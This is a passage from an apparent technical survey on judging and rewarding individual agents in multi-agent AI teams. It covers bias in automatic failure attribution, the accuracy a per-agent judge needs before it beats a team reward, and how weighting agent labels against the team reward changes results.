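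Who&When offers only limited evidence on such bias. Zhang, Yin and colleagues compared how often each Magentic-One agent was at fault with how often each method blamed it. All three methods blamed WebSurfer, the agent that operates the browser, most often, and WebSurfer did cause the most failures. The researchers conclude that automatic judges are more useful for finding a team's weakest member than for explaining single failures. But a judge that always blamed WebSurfer, without reading any logs, would also identify it as the weakest. A fair baseline for naming the agent would therefore be to always choose the one most often at fault, which is harder to beat than random guessing.

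How we question a judge can also bias its answers. The step-by-step method stops at the first step that the judge thinks is wrong. Suppose the judge always recognises the real error but also wrongly flags a random 10% of harmless steps. If the real error is at step 30, the search reaches it in only 4.7% of attempts, while it stops at step 1 in 10% of them. Repeating the whole search many times and taking the most common answer would therefore settle on step 1. Asking about each step several times and taking the majority answer before moving on would work much better, because it would remove most of the false alarms.

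Scripts judge the same behaviour the same way every time, so their errors are consistent rather than random. In Kim and colleagues' noise test, changing 10% of the labels at random lowered the accuracy of the reward model for crossings only from 99.3% to 95.0%. This shows that the model tolerates scattered mistakes, but the test didn't cover consistent ones, such as a script that misjudges every boat that turns sharply to avoid a collision.

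In a simulator, we can check the judge for bias by planting errors. We make one agent fail on purpose, vary which agent fails and its position in the sequence, and count how often the judge detects the error. If the judge detects the analyst's planted errors but misses the planner's, the prompt or the judge has to change.

### When is a team label better?

A per-agent label has to be fairly accurate before it is more useful than a sound judgement of the whole team. Suppose each of $N$ agents contributes +1 or −1 with equal probability and independently, and the judge gets the sign of one agent's contribution right with probability $q$, making errors at random. The correlation between the label and the contribution is then $2q - 1$. For the true team total, the correlation with one agent's contribution is $1/\sqrt{N}$, as calculated earlier. The per-agent label is therefore the better signal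 when

$$q > \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}\right).$$

| Agents in the team | Accuracy the per-agent judge has to exceed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 85% |
| 3 | 79% |
| 5 | 72% |
| 10 | 66% |
| 100 | 55% |

A mediocre judge of individual agents is worse than a good judge of the whole team when the team is small, but in a large team almost any individual judge that does better than chance is an improvement over judging the team as a whole. The Who&When figures don't fit this table directly, because picking the one agent at fault from several is a different task from marking each agent good or bad.

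Below the threshold, random errors only slow learning, since enough labels will still steer the agents in the right direction. A consistent bias can mislead them at any error rate. Suppose a judge is right about 90% of all actions, but always disapproves when a robot waits for a teammate to clear its path. According to the table, 90% is high enough for a team of any size, yet the robot will learn never to wait, and more labels will only reinforce this. The team total is a noisier signal, but in live training it would eventually favour waiting if waiting helps the team.

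When a skilled agent always works with beginners in a fixed set of recordings, more team labels can't correct the error. Even a judge below the threshold may then do better than team labels, provided that its errors are random.

Where a sound team reward exists, agents can also train on it together with the agent labels, but the results depend on how the two are weighted. Kim and colleagues varied the weight of the agent labels relative to the original reward for defending the island. At weights up to 5, the boats followed the rules more often and defended the island about as well as before. At weights of 25 or more, their success rate fell to zero.
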